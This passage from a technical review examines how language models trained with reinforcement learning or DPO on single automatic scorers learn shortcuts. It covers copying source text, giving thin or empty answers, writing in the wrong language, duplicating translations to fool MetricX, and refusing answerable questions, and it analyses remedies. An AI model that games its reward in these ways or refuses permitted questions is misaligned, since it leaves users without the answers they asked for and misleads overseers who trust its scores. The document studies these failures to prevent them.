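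Ye and colleagues checked overall quality only for the version with two scorers. A ChatGPT model compared its summaries with those of the starting models and preferred the starting models' summaries in seven of eight comparisons. The trained models won between 39.0% and 51.4% of the time. ChatGPT's stated reasons concerned detail. The trained models wrote more abstract summaries and left out specifics that might be wrong. Ye and colleagues suggest that lower fluency may also have contributed, but they didn't measure it separately. The clearest finding is therefore the loss of detail, which resembles the omissions in the 2023 study.

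They also report that early attempts to use a metric's score directly as a reinforcement-learning reward often led to *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of abilities a model had before, unless both the summariser and the scorer were large. They give no figures, and the term could cover broken language as well as shortening, but it fits the collapse of the small T5 model. Catastrophic forgetting never occurred in their DPO runs, probably in part because both summaries in each pair were probable outputs of the model itself and often differed by only a few words, so there was little chance of a garbled or half-length summary being labelled as the better one.

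### Repetition in longer summaries

Longer summaries leave more room for repetition. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to summarise hospital stays. Their scorer labelled each claim as supported by the patient's records, contradicted by them or not addressed in them. These labels are much like the three classes of an entailment classifier.

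One version of the training ranked candidate summaries by entailment labels alone, averaged over the number of claims. The chosen summaries contained on average 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. After DPO, the model had a duplication score of 0.090, compared with 0.018 for a model trained on pairs that also controlled for repetition and the number of claims. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, identified fewer supported claims in the entailment-only model's summaries (12.4 against 13.1) and a higher share of contradicted ones.

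The scorer may have caused little or none of this repetition, although a single-score reward would be expected to cause it. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on randomly chosen pairs with random labels, and its duplication score was almost as high, at 0.084. If the starting model already repeated itself about that often, training on the claim labels did not correct it. That would still be a weakness of the scorer. Averaging over claims can reward repetition, just as averaging over sentences can.

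Shortening was also avoidable. On the original test set, the main model, trained with all the controls, wrote longer summaries than the starting model (2,159 characters against 1,855), yet the share of claims GPT-4o marked as contradicted fell from 11.6% to 6.4%.

There is reasonably good evidence that entailment training favours leaving out risky details in current models, but little evidence on how it affects fluency. In these later studies, the summarisers trained on factual support alone had at most 8 billion parameters and dated from early 2025 or before. The clearest measured drop in a summariser's fluency comes from a different kind of training. When Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) trained BART-large on the sum of four scores, including fluency, the model's fluency score still fell from 0.864 to 0.465 (*Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*).

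New data on training with entailment alone may be scarce for a while, because some recent projects reward completeness from the start. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write clinical notes, rewarding both factual support and completeness. GPT-5, acting as evaluator, found fewer omissions and invented facts in the trained model's notes than in the starting model's. *ASCRIBE* (2026), a system for Thai clinical notes, uses five rewards, including one for factual support and one for completeness.

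## Source-grounded answers trained on sentence support alone

The largest summariser that Roit and colleagues trained copied little from the articles it summarised. Models that answer questions from retrieved passages have done much worse under a similar reward. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search step finds passages relevant to a question and the model writes an answer from them. Pham and colleagues trained such models to raise the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. Their scorer, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, estimates the probability that the passages support a sentence, and the sentence counts as supported if that probability is at least 0.5.

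### Why copying pays

Pham and colleagues treat a word as copied if it belongs to a run of five words that also appears in the passages. They call a sentence *copied* if at least half its words are copied, and *authored* otherwise.

Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which a share ρ are copied. The scorer accepts a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones. It therefore accepts nρ × s_c + n(1 − ρ) × s_a sentences in total, and dividing by n gives the reward:

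> R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the scorer accepts sentences copied from the source more often than sentences the model writes itself, the model can raise its expected reward by replacing its own sentences with copied ones, even though its own writing is no more accurate.

On ASQA, a collection of factual questions that call for long answers, the scorer rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied, so the acceptance rates are s_a = 0.847 and s_c = 0.958. A ten-sentence answer has an expected reward of 0.847 + 0.2 × 0.111 = 0.869 if two sentences are copied, and 0.936 if eight are. To reach 0.936 with only two copied sentences, the model would have to cut the rejection rate of its own sentences from 15.3% to about 7%, which is much harder than copying more sentences.

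A more accurate scorer would still give the model an incentive to copy from the source. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked the unsupported parts, 12.2% of sentences the model wrote in its own words contain errors, compared with 1.9% of copied sentences.

Summarisation researchers had anticipated this problem. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods for making summaries more faithful with a control that copied just as much from the source text. The methods did not consistently beat the control, so some of their apparent gains came from copying.

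### What the models learned

The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on ASQA before and after training. "Empty" is the share of the model's supported sentences that the scorer would also accept with only the question as evidence. Exact match is the share of reference short answers that appear in the model's answer.

| Training | Reward | Exact match | Length in words | Copied words | Refusals | Empty |
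|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

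Plain GRPO without a KL penalty raised the reward close to its maximum, but the answers lost much of their content. By the end of training, 81.0% of answers contained no authored sentence, up from 15.4%.

Under the same training, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, developed a different shortcut. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward reached 99.8 while its exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5. Copying dropped from 45.5% of words to 4.6%, so a developer who monitored only copying would have thought the model had improved.

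DPO did less damage than plain GRPO, but the comparison isn't quite fair because only DPO limits drift from the reference model. DPO led to more copying and fewer refusals than GRPO with a KL penalty. The preference pairs themselves favoured copying, since the highest-scoring answers, picked from eight per question, contained more copied text than the average answer for every model and collection tested.

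They then built pairs in which the two answers' copied shares differed by at most two percentage points and their sentence counts by at most one. Copying still rose, from 38.8% to 44.9%. One likely reason is that the scorer is also biased towards authored sentences that stay close to the source. It accepted 91.4% of authored sentences in the top third for similarity to a passage sentence, but only 74.8% of those in the bottom third. Matching pairs on exact copying does not remove this bias from the labels.

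### Was the prose still fluent?

The problems in these experiments are copied text, short answers and answers with little information. Pham and colleagues did not measure grammar or fluency, so their results can't show whether either got worse. "A song was released." is grammatical, and most copied sentences probably are too.

Copying can still make an answer read badly, because sentences from different places may not fit together. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people rate answers from four AI search engines. Bing Chat kept closest to the wording of its sources and had the most accurate citations, but it received the lowest ratings for fluency (4.40 out of 5) and usefulness (4.34). YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest ratings (4.59 and 4.62). Citation accuracy and usefulness had a correlation of −0.96 across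 the four engines, though four are too few to establish a general rule. The fluency ratings differed little, so any harm from copying was small.

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) used DPO to teach models to copy more wording from the passages they are given, so that they would rely on the passages over their own memory. On a test with passages that contradict common knowledge, their version of Llama-3-8B was 92.8% accurate after training on only 365 examples, while the best rival method reached 80.2% with 18,000.

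Long and colleagues measured fluency, using perplexity, when they prompted models to write the high-copying answers for the training data. The strictest prompt allowed a model only to select and reorder source sentences. With Mistral-7B, these answers had an average perplexity of 47.3, compared with 21.0 when the model could revise its answer for both copying and fluency. The strict prompt also did worse with the three other models tested. Long and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to missing connecting words. This explanation is plausible, although perplexity is an imperfect measure of fluency.

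### Single defences

The KL penalty led to more empty sentences, as well as the shorter answers and extra refusals. Pham and colleagues used the GRPO default coefficient of 0.04 without tuning it, so we can't tell from their runs how good a compromise a stronger penalty would offer.

The copy penalty subtracts λ times the share of copied words from the reward. For Qwen3.5-9B, λ was 0.071, the gap between s_c and s_a on the training questions, so that copying a sentence would earn no more than writing one. Trained with this penalty, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the ASQA questions. Its refusals, which state that the passages do not contain the answer, have few or no copied words. The scorer must have scored them highly most of the time, since the average reward was still 92.0. Across all the models and collections, 47.2% of the refusals after this training were on questions that the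 passages at least partly answered.

The small copy penalty may have had such a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small differences. If all eight answers to a question are fully supported, their rewards differ only by the copy penalty.

The copy penalty mainly made the Llama models' answers shorter, cutting them to between 56% and 89% of their original length, depending on the model and collection.

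Chen and colleagues found a similar shift when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual precision alone, using VeriScore as the reward. Its answers beat the original model's in 43.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Adding a small reward for the number of correct facts raised both precision and the number of correct facts, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. Replacing the reward for the number of facts with one for relevance and overall quality raised the win rate to 54.4%. An added reward can therefore work if it measures the quality being lost.

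A penalty for thin answers must be large enough to offset the advantage of making fewer claims. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an answer one point if every claim was supported and zero otherwise, then subtracted up to 0.2 if the answer was thin. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A one-claim answer that receives the full penalty still scores higher on average (0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75) than a ten-claim answer with no penalty (0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60). After training, Qwen3-4B gave fully supported answers to 82.4% of questions about supplied documents, up from 47.1%, but the average number of claims fell from 8.5 to 4.5.

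Much the same team later removed the penalty for thin answers to test the support reward by itself. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of fully supported answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, while its score for covering the points a good answer needs fell from 0.459 to 0.334. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the number of claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6. These all-or-nothing rewards should favour brevity even more than the one Pham and colleagues used, because an answer loses its whole reward if a single claim is unsupported.

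### Giving credit to individual sentences

Pham and colleagues propose a remedy called *authored-sentence credit*, which changes both the reward and the advantage. It puts each sentence through three tests:

1. The sentence must be authored, with fewer than half its words copied.
2. It must say more than the question. The scorer checks the sentence again with the question in place of the passages, and the sentence fails if the scorer still accepts it.
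3. The passages must support it. A sentence earns nothing if the scorer's probability p is 0.5 or less, and 1 − ln(p)/ln(0.5) if it is higher. A probability of 0.6 earns 0.26, 0.9 earns 0.85, and 1 earns full credit.

The sentence's credit is the product of the three test results, the first two of which are either 0 or 1. If the sentence fails any test, it gets zero credit, but the other sentences in the answer keep theirs.

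The method then computes advantages by pooling all the sentences from the eight answers to a question and applying the GRPO formula to their credits, rather than comparing whole answers as standard GRPO does. Every token in a sentence gets that sentence's advantage.

A small example from the paper shows the difference. One answer has two supported sentences of the model's own and one copied sentence, for a reward of 1. Another has two supported sentences of its own and one unsupported sentence, for a reward of 2/3. If every supported authored sentence earns full credit, the advantages are:

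| Sentence | Standard GRPO | Authored-sentence credit |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, two supported authored sentences | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| First answer, copied sentence | +1.00 | −1.41 |
| Second answer, two supported authored sentences | −1.00 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, unsupported sentence | −1.00 | −1.41 |

Standard GRPO makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two good sentences less likely. This happens often in real samples. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would have changed, it would have made 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, along with 58.8% of the empty ones and 75.5% of the supported authored ones that weren't empty.

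With the new advantages, a sentence that fails a test always ranks last in its pool, and its advantage is negative if any other sentence earns credit. The researchers prove this, but the proof covers only what the tests can detect. A close paraphrase that changes one word in every five would pass the copy test because it breaks all the five-word runs.

A scrambled source sentence would pass it too. If the scorer were as insensitive to word order as the older classifiers that Sinha and colleagues tested, a copied sentence that earns no credit could earn some once its words were scrambled. None of the three tests would penalise the bad grammar, so only the KL penalty would discourage it. The answers printed in the paper are ordinary prose and show no sign of scrambling.

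### Results

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on five collections of questions, three of them held out of training. They used the same KL penalty for every method. The table gives averages over the five collections for Qwen3.5-9B. The "sentence reward" scores each sentence for support and compares it with other sentences, but omits the tests for copying and emptiness. "Errors" is the share of authored sentences that a separate judge, Gemma-4-31B, rejected outright.

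| Training | Errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Empty | Refusals | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% | 97 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% | 83 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% | 29 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% | 92 |
| Authored-sentence credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% | 109 |

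The model with the copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate because it refuses to answer four questions out of five. Error rates therefore mean little without a measure of how much the model still writes. Across the 20 combinations of model and collection, authored-sentence credit cut the error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. In all 20, the model copied less, wrote fewer empty sentences and refused less often than before training.

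Authored-sentence credit did not have the lowest average error rate for any of the four models. With Qwen3.5-4B, its error rate was 5.4%, while GRPO with a KL penalty reached 3.1% by refusing 43.9% of questions. The researchers exclude a result from their ranking of error rates if copying, emptiness or refusals rose by more than three percentage points, or if answers shrank below 85% of their original length. With these exclusions, authored-sentence credit has the lowest error rate in 18 of 20 combinations. If the limit on increases is raised from three points to ten, the method has the lowest error rate in only 8.

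A comparison without a cut-off is more convincing. In 19 of the 20 combinations, no other method had both a lower error rate and at least as many supported authored sentences. In the remaining combination, one method did, but its answers were half as long.

A held-out scorer counted the supported sentences, but it is closely related to the scorer used in training. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced this family of small fact-checking models, which are trained on artificial examples of factual errors created with GPT-4's help. Related scorers can make the same mistakes, as the machine translation experiments showed. In 19 of 20 combinations, AlignScore, which is from a different family, also accepted a larger share of the authored sentences after training.

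### Which parts of the remedy matter

Using Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers removed or replaced one part of the method at a time. Without the copy test, the share of copied words rose to 33.3%, above the untrained model's 28.1%, and the model wrote fewer supported sentences of its own. Without the test for emptiness, the share of empty sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%, and the error rate on expert-written questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

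Going back to one advantage per answer slightly increased the number of supported authored sentences, from 3.0 to 3.3 per answer, but raised the error rate on four of the five collections. Replacing the graded credit with pass or fail raised the error rate on all five, though by less than one percentage point each.

Some of these differences may be noise. Two runs of the full method with different random seeds had error rates of 4.5% and 3.4% on ASQA, a larger gap than many of those between versions. The return of copying and the doubled error rate on expert questions are larger changes and harder to attribute to noise.

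### Judges and human readers

Two language-model judges also compared each method's whole answers with the untrained model's. Authored-sentence credit roughly tied, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. GRPO with a KL penalty won about 43% of its comparisons, and GRPO with a copy penalty won between 31% and 35%.

Part of the advantage over the other methods is tied to answer length. Against GRPO with a KL penalty, authored-sentence credit won 56.4% of comparisons under the first judge, but 50.1% after a correction for length. Pham and colleagues reply that the correction also removes credit for the additional supported sentences, which is a fair objection because those sentences make answers longer. Judges were told to consider clarity only when two answers were otherwise equal, so the win rates are very weak evidence about fluency.

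Human annotators, who did not know which model had written each sentence, checked one authored sentence from each of 250 answers by Llama-3.1-8B before and after training. They found 33.2% unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a reduction of only about a quarter. For the same model and collection, the error rate measured by the automatic judge fell by 38%.

The annotators also compared whole answers. Out of 75 pairs, they preferred authored-sentence credit to the untrained model in 22, preferred the untrained model in 12 and called the rest ties. This difference could be due to chance. Their preference for authored-sentence credit over GRPO with a KL penalty was somewhat clearer, at 28 to 14.

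### Limits of the method

Because the copy test only matches strings of words, the researchers checked whether models had learned to evade it. After training, near-copies were rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations, and fewer authored sentences fell just below the copying threshold. The researchers tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters and trained each competing method only once per model.

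The method also discourages correct refusals. According to the judge, the passages lacked the answer in 85.4% of cases where the untrained models refused. After training with authored-sentence credit, the models answered most of these questions anyway, and their answers won only 32.3% of the judge's comparisons with the original refusals. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate objective that teaches the model when to refuse.

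## Fluency loss under other single scorers

Rewards for entailment and sentence support have mostly made text shorter, less informative or more heavily copied. Other automatic scores have damaged the language itself more, producing sentence fragments, translations in the wrong language and reasoning that switches languages partway through.

### Word overlap with a reference summary

The oldest clear case comes from Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained a small neural network to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose reference summaries are several sentences long. The reward was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the summary and the reference. The words don't have to be adjacent, so a summary can leave out the words between two matches and still get credit for both.

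For each article, the model produced one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable next word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it scored higher than the other one, and less likely if it scored lower. There was no KL penalty. The table compares this model with one trained only to predict the reference summaries and one trained on both objectives. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary's readability and relevance from 1 to 10.

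| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE-L reward produced the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the least readable summaries. Relevance fell much less than readability. One summary, of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, began with two good sentences and then broke into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.0, while the readable summary from the model trained only on references scored 41.6. Rewarding ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, produced summaries that nearly always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

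To repair the damage, Paulus and colleagues mixed two losses:

> γ × (ROUGE-L loss) + (1 − γ) × (likelihood loss), with γ = 0.9984

The likelihood loss is the ordinary loss from supervised training on the human-written summaries. The two losses are on different scales, so its small weight of 0.0016 is a poor guide to its influence. Like a KL penalty, it keeps the model near ordinary prose, but it pulls towards human summaries instead of an earlier version of the model. The mixture lost about two points of ROUGE-L and had the best readability of the three.

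Besides using the likelihood loss, Paulus and colleagues barred the model from repeating any three-word sequence when generating test summaries. Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a somewhat different network on the same mixture without that rule, and 66.8% of the five-word sequences in its CNN and Daily Mail summaries were repeats. In Paulus and colleagues' model, the likelihood loss may have fixed the fragments while the ban hid a tendency to repeat.

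### Replacing the scorer instead

If ROUGE is simply a bad scorer, a better one might keep summaries readable without a likelihood loss. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) claim to have shown this in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*. They blanked out names in sentences from the article and had a question-answering model recover them from the summary. One score was the model's confidence in the right answer, and another was the overlap between its answer and the right one. The model had learned from ordinary language, so a garbled summary should make the answers harder to find.

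They combined these two scores with ROUGE-L, using weights fitted to the human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. On those ratings, the confidence score had a correlation of 0.33 with readability, compared with 0.13 for ROUGE-L. Three people then rated summaries of 50 new articles:

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
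| ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Three scores, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Three scores, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

The fitted reward improved relevance with almost no loss of readability. Scialom and colleagues conclude that they did not need the likelihood loss to prevent unreadable summaries, but their experiment doesn't support this because they never removed that loss. They set γ to 0.5 for both three-score rewards, which gives the likelihood loss a weight of 0.5, about 300 times the weight Paulus and colleagues used. They state this setting only for those rewards, so the gap between 2.14 and 6.96 may partly reflect different amounts of likelihood training.

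The comparison between equal and fitted weights is fairer, since both runs used the same γ. The fitted formula, which was based on human ratings, gave the two models almost identical average scores (136.43 and 136.40), yet raters put their readability a full point apart. The less readable model was trained with a third of the weight on ROUGE-L, while the other had less than a quarter.

Li and colleagues removed the likelihood loss after the initial supervised training. Their reward was BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context. One of their examples shows why BERTScore might protect fluency better than ROUGE. Headlines ending "vote yes to euro" and "vote yes to euro euro" both had a ROUGE-L score of 93.47, but the repeated word lowered BERTScore from 96.63 to 95.05.

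On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, judges found the BERTScore model's summaries more fluent than those of the model trained on ROUGE-L and likelihood in 54.0% of comparisons, and less fluent in 31.7%. The share of five-word sequences that were repeats fell to 22.0%. Adding the likelihood loss back made little difference (26.0%), but giving ROUGE-L half the reward raised the share to 50.4%. This is good evidence that the choice of scorer affects fluency by itself. However, the comparison model was easy to beat because its summaries were constantly repetitive, and a summary with a fifth of its phrases repeated still reads badly.

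### Translation quality scores

Neural quality scores are far better than ROUGE at recognising meaning, but they also have gaps. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual model, with GRPO to improve translation into languages with few existing translations to learn from. It used MetricX, a scorer that can judge a translation from the source sentence alone, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

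The next table shows results for three versions of the reward. The last two columns cover translations from the main test languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU. xCOMET is a neural metric that was not part of the reward, and the researchers assigned its minimum score to translations in the wrong language.

| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.7% | 83.0 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
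| Quality score | 92.4% | 40.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Quality score and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| Quality score, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65.2 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
| *Human references* | 0.0% | 62.0 | | |

With the MetricX quality score alone, nearly all translations were in the wrong language. MetricX does not check which language the user asked for, so a good Korean translation can get a high score when the request was for Chinese. That translation is useless to someone who reads only Chinese, but it may be fluent Korean, so it isn't fluency loss in the strict sense. The average length of 40 tokens doesn't prove that the model left things out either, since languages differ in how many tokens they need for the same sentence.

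The KL penalty was much too weak to prevent this. The untrained model already used the wrong language 7.7% of the time, so moving to 92.4% could require a KL divergence of as little as 2.1. With a coefficient of 0.01, that gives a penalty of about 0.02, which is tiny compared with GRPO's rescaled rewards.

Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct learned to get high MetricX scores by writing its translation twice in every output. MetricX can also compare a translation with a reference, in which case it receives the source, translation and reference joined into one input. The second copy therefore looked like a reference that matched the translation exactly. The 8-billion-parameter models did not do this. Any count of repeated phrases would detect the duplication.

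Liu and colleagues show other high-scoring outputs, including an English paraphrase of an English sentence (−3.08) and a Chinese translation with an invented clause saying that athletes don't have to worry about safety (−2.05). An exact copy of the source sentence can get a perfect score.

The repaired reward has three parts:

> reward = −25 if the output is in the wrong language
>
> reward = quality score + 20 × word-alignment score otherwise

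An embedding model calculates word alignment by pairing source words with translated words of similar meaning. The score is an F1 that combines the share of translated words that have a match and the share of source words that have one. Invented words lower the first share, and omissions lower the second.

Adding only the language check corrected the output language but left the translations too long. spBLEU fell below its value before training, while xCOMET rose. xCOMET is a neural metric similar in design to MetricX, so this looks like the metric interference that Pombal and colleagues measured. Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU to added content, but the untrained model's translations were slightly longer, so length can't be the whole explanation. Word alignment brought the length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU above its starting value.

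Scoring by word alignment encourages translations that mix two languages, because a source word copied into the translation matches itself. The language detector often missed such mixtures, so the researchers added a tool that finds the foreign segments and masks them before the remaining text is scored.

Human annotators compared the final trained model with the untrained one on two language pairs. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the untrained model in 24%. For English to Kannada, they preferred the trained model in 51% of cases and the untrained model in 10%. They judged overall quality, so these results don't measure fluency separately.

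Training on a translation reward does not necessarily damage the language. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's subtitle translations from those of a weaker model, which it did with 99.5% accuracy. A translation model trained on this reward began adding lines that were not in the source. GPT-4o's ratings of its translations rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Translation length stayed normal, and *RIVAL* reports invented content but does not mention broken sentences.

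### A grammar parser

None of these scorers measures grammar. *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) rewarded it directly in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian, using *dependency parsers*, programs that work out which words in a sentence depend on which. The main language model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, wrote several continuations from the first few words of a sentence. The researchers scored these and turned them into preference pairs for DPO, keeping only pairs whose scores differed enough.

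For Danish, a continuation with no valid sentence scored −1. Any other continuation scored

> 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 × share of valid sentences + 0.3 × depth + 0.2 × diversity)

Depth measures how many layers of dependency a sentence has. Diversity is the average share of distinct words in a sliding window of 20 words. A parser will accept the same good sentence five times in a row, so the diversity term is included to penalise repetition. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the Danish method at a time.

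| Danish model | Outputs accepted by the parser | Perplexity | Gap between parsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, four rounds | 99.5% | 19.8 | 0.10 |
| No diversity term | 98.5% | 32.5 | 0.22 |
| No minimum score difference for pairs | 95.5% | 32.7 | 0.09 |
| No bonus for a valid parse | 77.0% | 12.2 | 0.27 |
| Pass-or-fail verdicts only | 69.0% | 54.3 | 0.29 |

Without the diversity term, the parser still accepted 98.5% of outputs, but perplexity was 32.5 instead of 19.8. This is weaker evidence of rising grammar scores and falling fluency than it seems. The researchers measured each model's perplexity on 500 Wikipedia sentences, not on its own outputs, so a higher value means the trained model predicts ordinary Danish less well. That suggests drift but doesn't show that its writing is bad. Perplexity rose just as much when they kept the diversity term and dropped the minimum score difference.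 An output also counted as accepted if it contained a single valid sentence, whatever came after it.

In a separate Danish run with the parser reward alone, however, the share of accepted outputs fell from 69.0% to 61.0%, below the starting model's, and word diversity fell from 0.903 to 0.831. No native speakers rated either model, so it is unclear how well the models' text read.

#### Checking with a second parser

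To detect reward hacking, Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues ran a second parser, Stanza, trained on different data. They took the share of sentences that the reward parser accepted and subtracted Stanza's average quality score for the same prompts. If the reward parser accepts 95% of sentences and the Stanza score is 0.70, the gap is 0.25. They flagged a model if its gap was above 0.20, if its word diversity dropped by more than 0.10, or if repeats made up more than 15% of its four-word sequences.

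Stanza is a held-out scorer here, but the gap is hard to interpret because the Stanza score combines validity with sentence depth. A model that switched to short, simple sentences could widen its gap even if both parsers accepted every sentence. The separate repetition check is useful because both parsers may accept repetitive text.

For Icelandic, the gap was 0.465 before any training, because that version of Stanza had learned from texts written between the 10th and 18th centuries. The researchers instead flagged models that did better on the reward parser while falling below the starting model on Stanza:

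| Icelandic model | Accepted by reward parser | Accepted by Stanza |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.4% | 75.8% |
| GRPO | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Score-weighted DPO, sampling during training | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| *SAGA*, one round | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| *SAGA*, two rounds | 85.4% | 72.0% |

They report that the two online methods gamed the reward while *SAGA* did not. With 400 test outputs per model, GRPO's drop of one percentage point on Stanza is well within the noise, and a drop of four points isn't far outside it. If the online methods' results count as reward hacking, *SAGA*'s second round should too, though the researchers don't mark it that way. They stopped after one round for Icelandic, which is the right use of a held-out scorer.

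Human ratings of the full method are more encouraging. Native speakers preferred its output to the starting model's in 80% of decided comparisons for Icelandic and 69% for Danish, but had no preference for Norwegian, where the test used a different model. Icelandic raters scored fluency half a point higher on a five-point scale and grammar almost the same. But training on grammar lowered the Icelandic model's exact-match score on a reading test from 24.5 to 14.3.

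The most broken text in the study came from a smaller Icelandic model trained with ordinary DPO on fixed pairs of clean and deliberately corrupted sentences. When it summarised Wikipedia articles, its word diversity fell from 0.776 before training to 0.113 after, or about two different words in every 20. The pairs always favoured correct sentences, so bad labels are an unlikely cause. The DPO loss allows probability to move to text outside the pairs, so training may instead have made looping text more likely.

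### Checking only the final answer

A scorer for mathematics can be almost perfectly accurate and still leave most of the text unchecked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained to reason through reinforcement learning, without supervised examples of reasoning. The reward checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning became long and hard to read, and occasionally mixed English and Chinese within one response.

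The developers attribute the mixing to the starting model, which had been trained on text in both languages. The reward did not discourage it. The KL penalty did little to correct it, because the coefficient was 0.001 and the developers replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. After the first replacement, the penalty compared the model with a version of itself that had already drifted.

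For R1, the successor model, they added a language-consistency reward:

> number of words in the target language / total number of words in the reasoning

They added this share directly to the other rewards. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a correct answer with 70% of its reasoning in the target language earns 1.7, and a wrong answer entirely in that language earns 1. The reward therefore shouldn't favour wrong answers in the target language over correct answers that mix languages, but when two answers are equally correct, the one with more of its reasoning in the target language earns more.

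The term made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics results stayed about the same and coding results were slightly worse. R1 was also more readable because its developers trained it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning and ran another round of supervised training later.

#### Later evidence on mixed languages

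Researchers disagree about whether language consistency has to reduce accuracy. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied 15 languages in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* and found that models mixed languages most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. Models also mixed more on harder tasks, though their final answers mostly stayed in the language of the prompt. When the researchers forced models to reason about Hindi logic puzzles in Latin script, accuracy rose by a relative 44% to 115%. Reasoning in Hindi's own script gave the worst results. A language-consistency reward could therefore reduce accuracy much more in Hindi than in English or Chinese.

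*LANG* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a 3-billion-parameter model. Prompting it to reason in the user's language raised language consistency on one benchmark from 23.3% to 85.1%, but accuracy fell by 11.3%. Training without a language constraint raised accuracy but lowered consistency. The method proposed in *LANG* adds hints in the target language during training and reaches nearly perfect consistency without losing accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites another small model whose consistency fell to zero under an accuracy-only reward. Adding a consistency term to the reward restored consistency without reducing accuracy. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on how well the model can already reason in the language.

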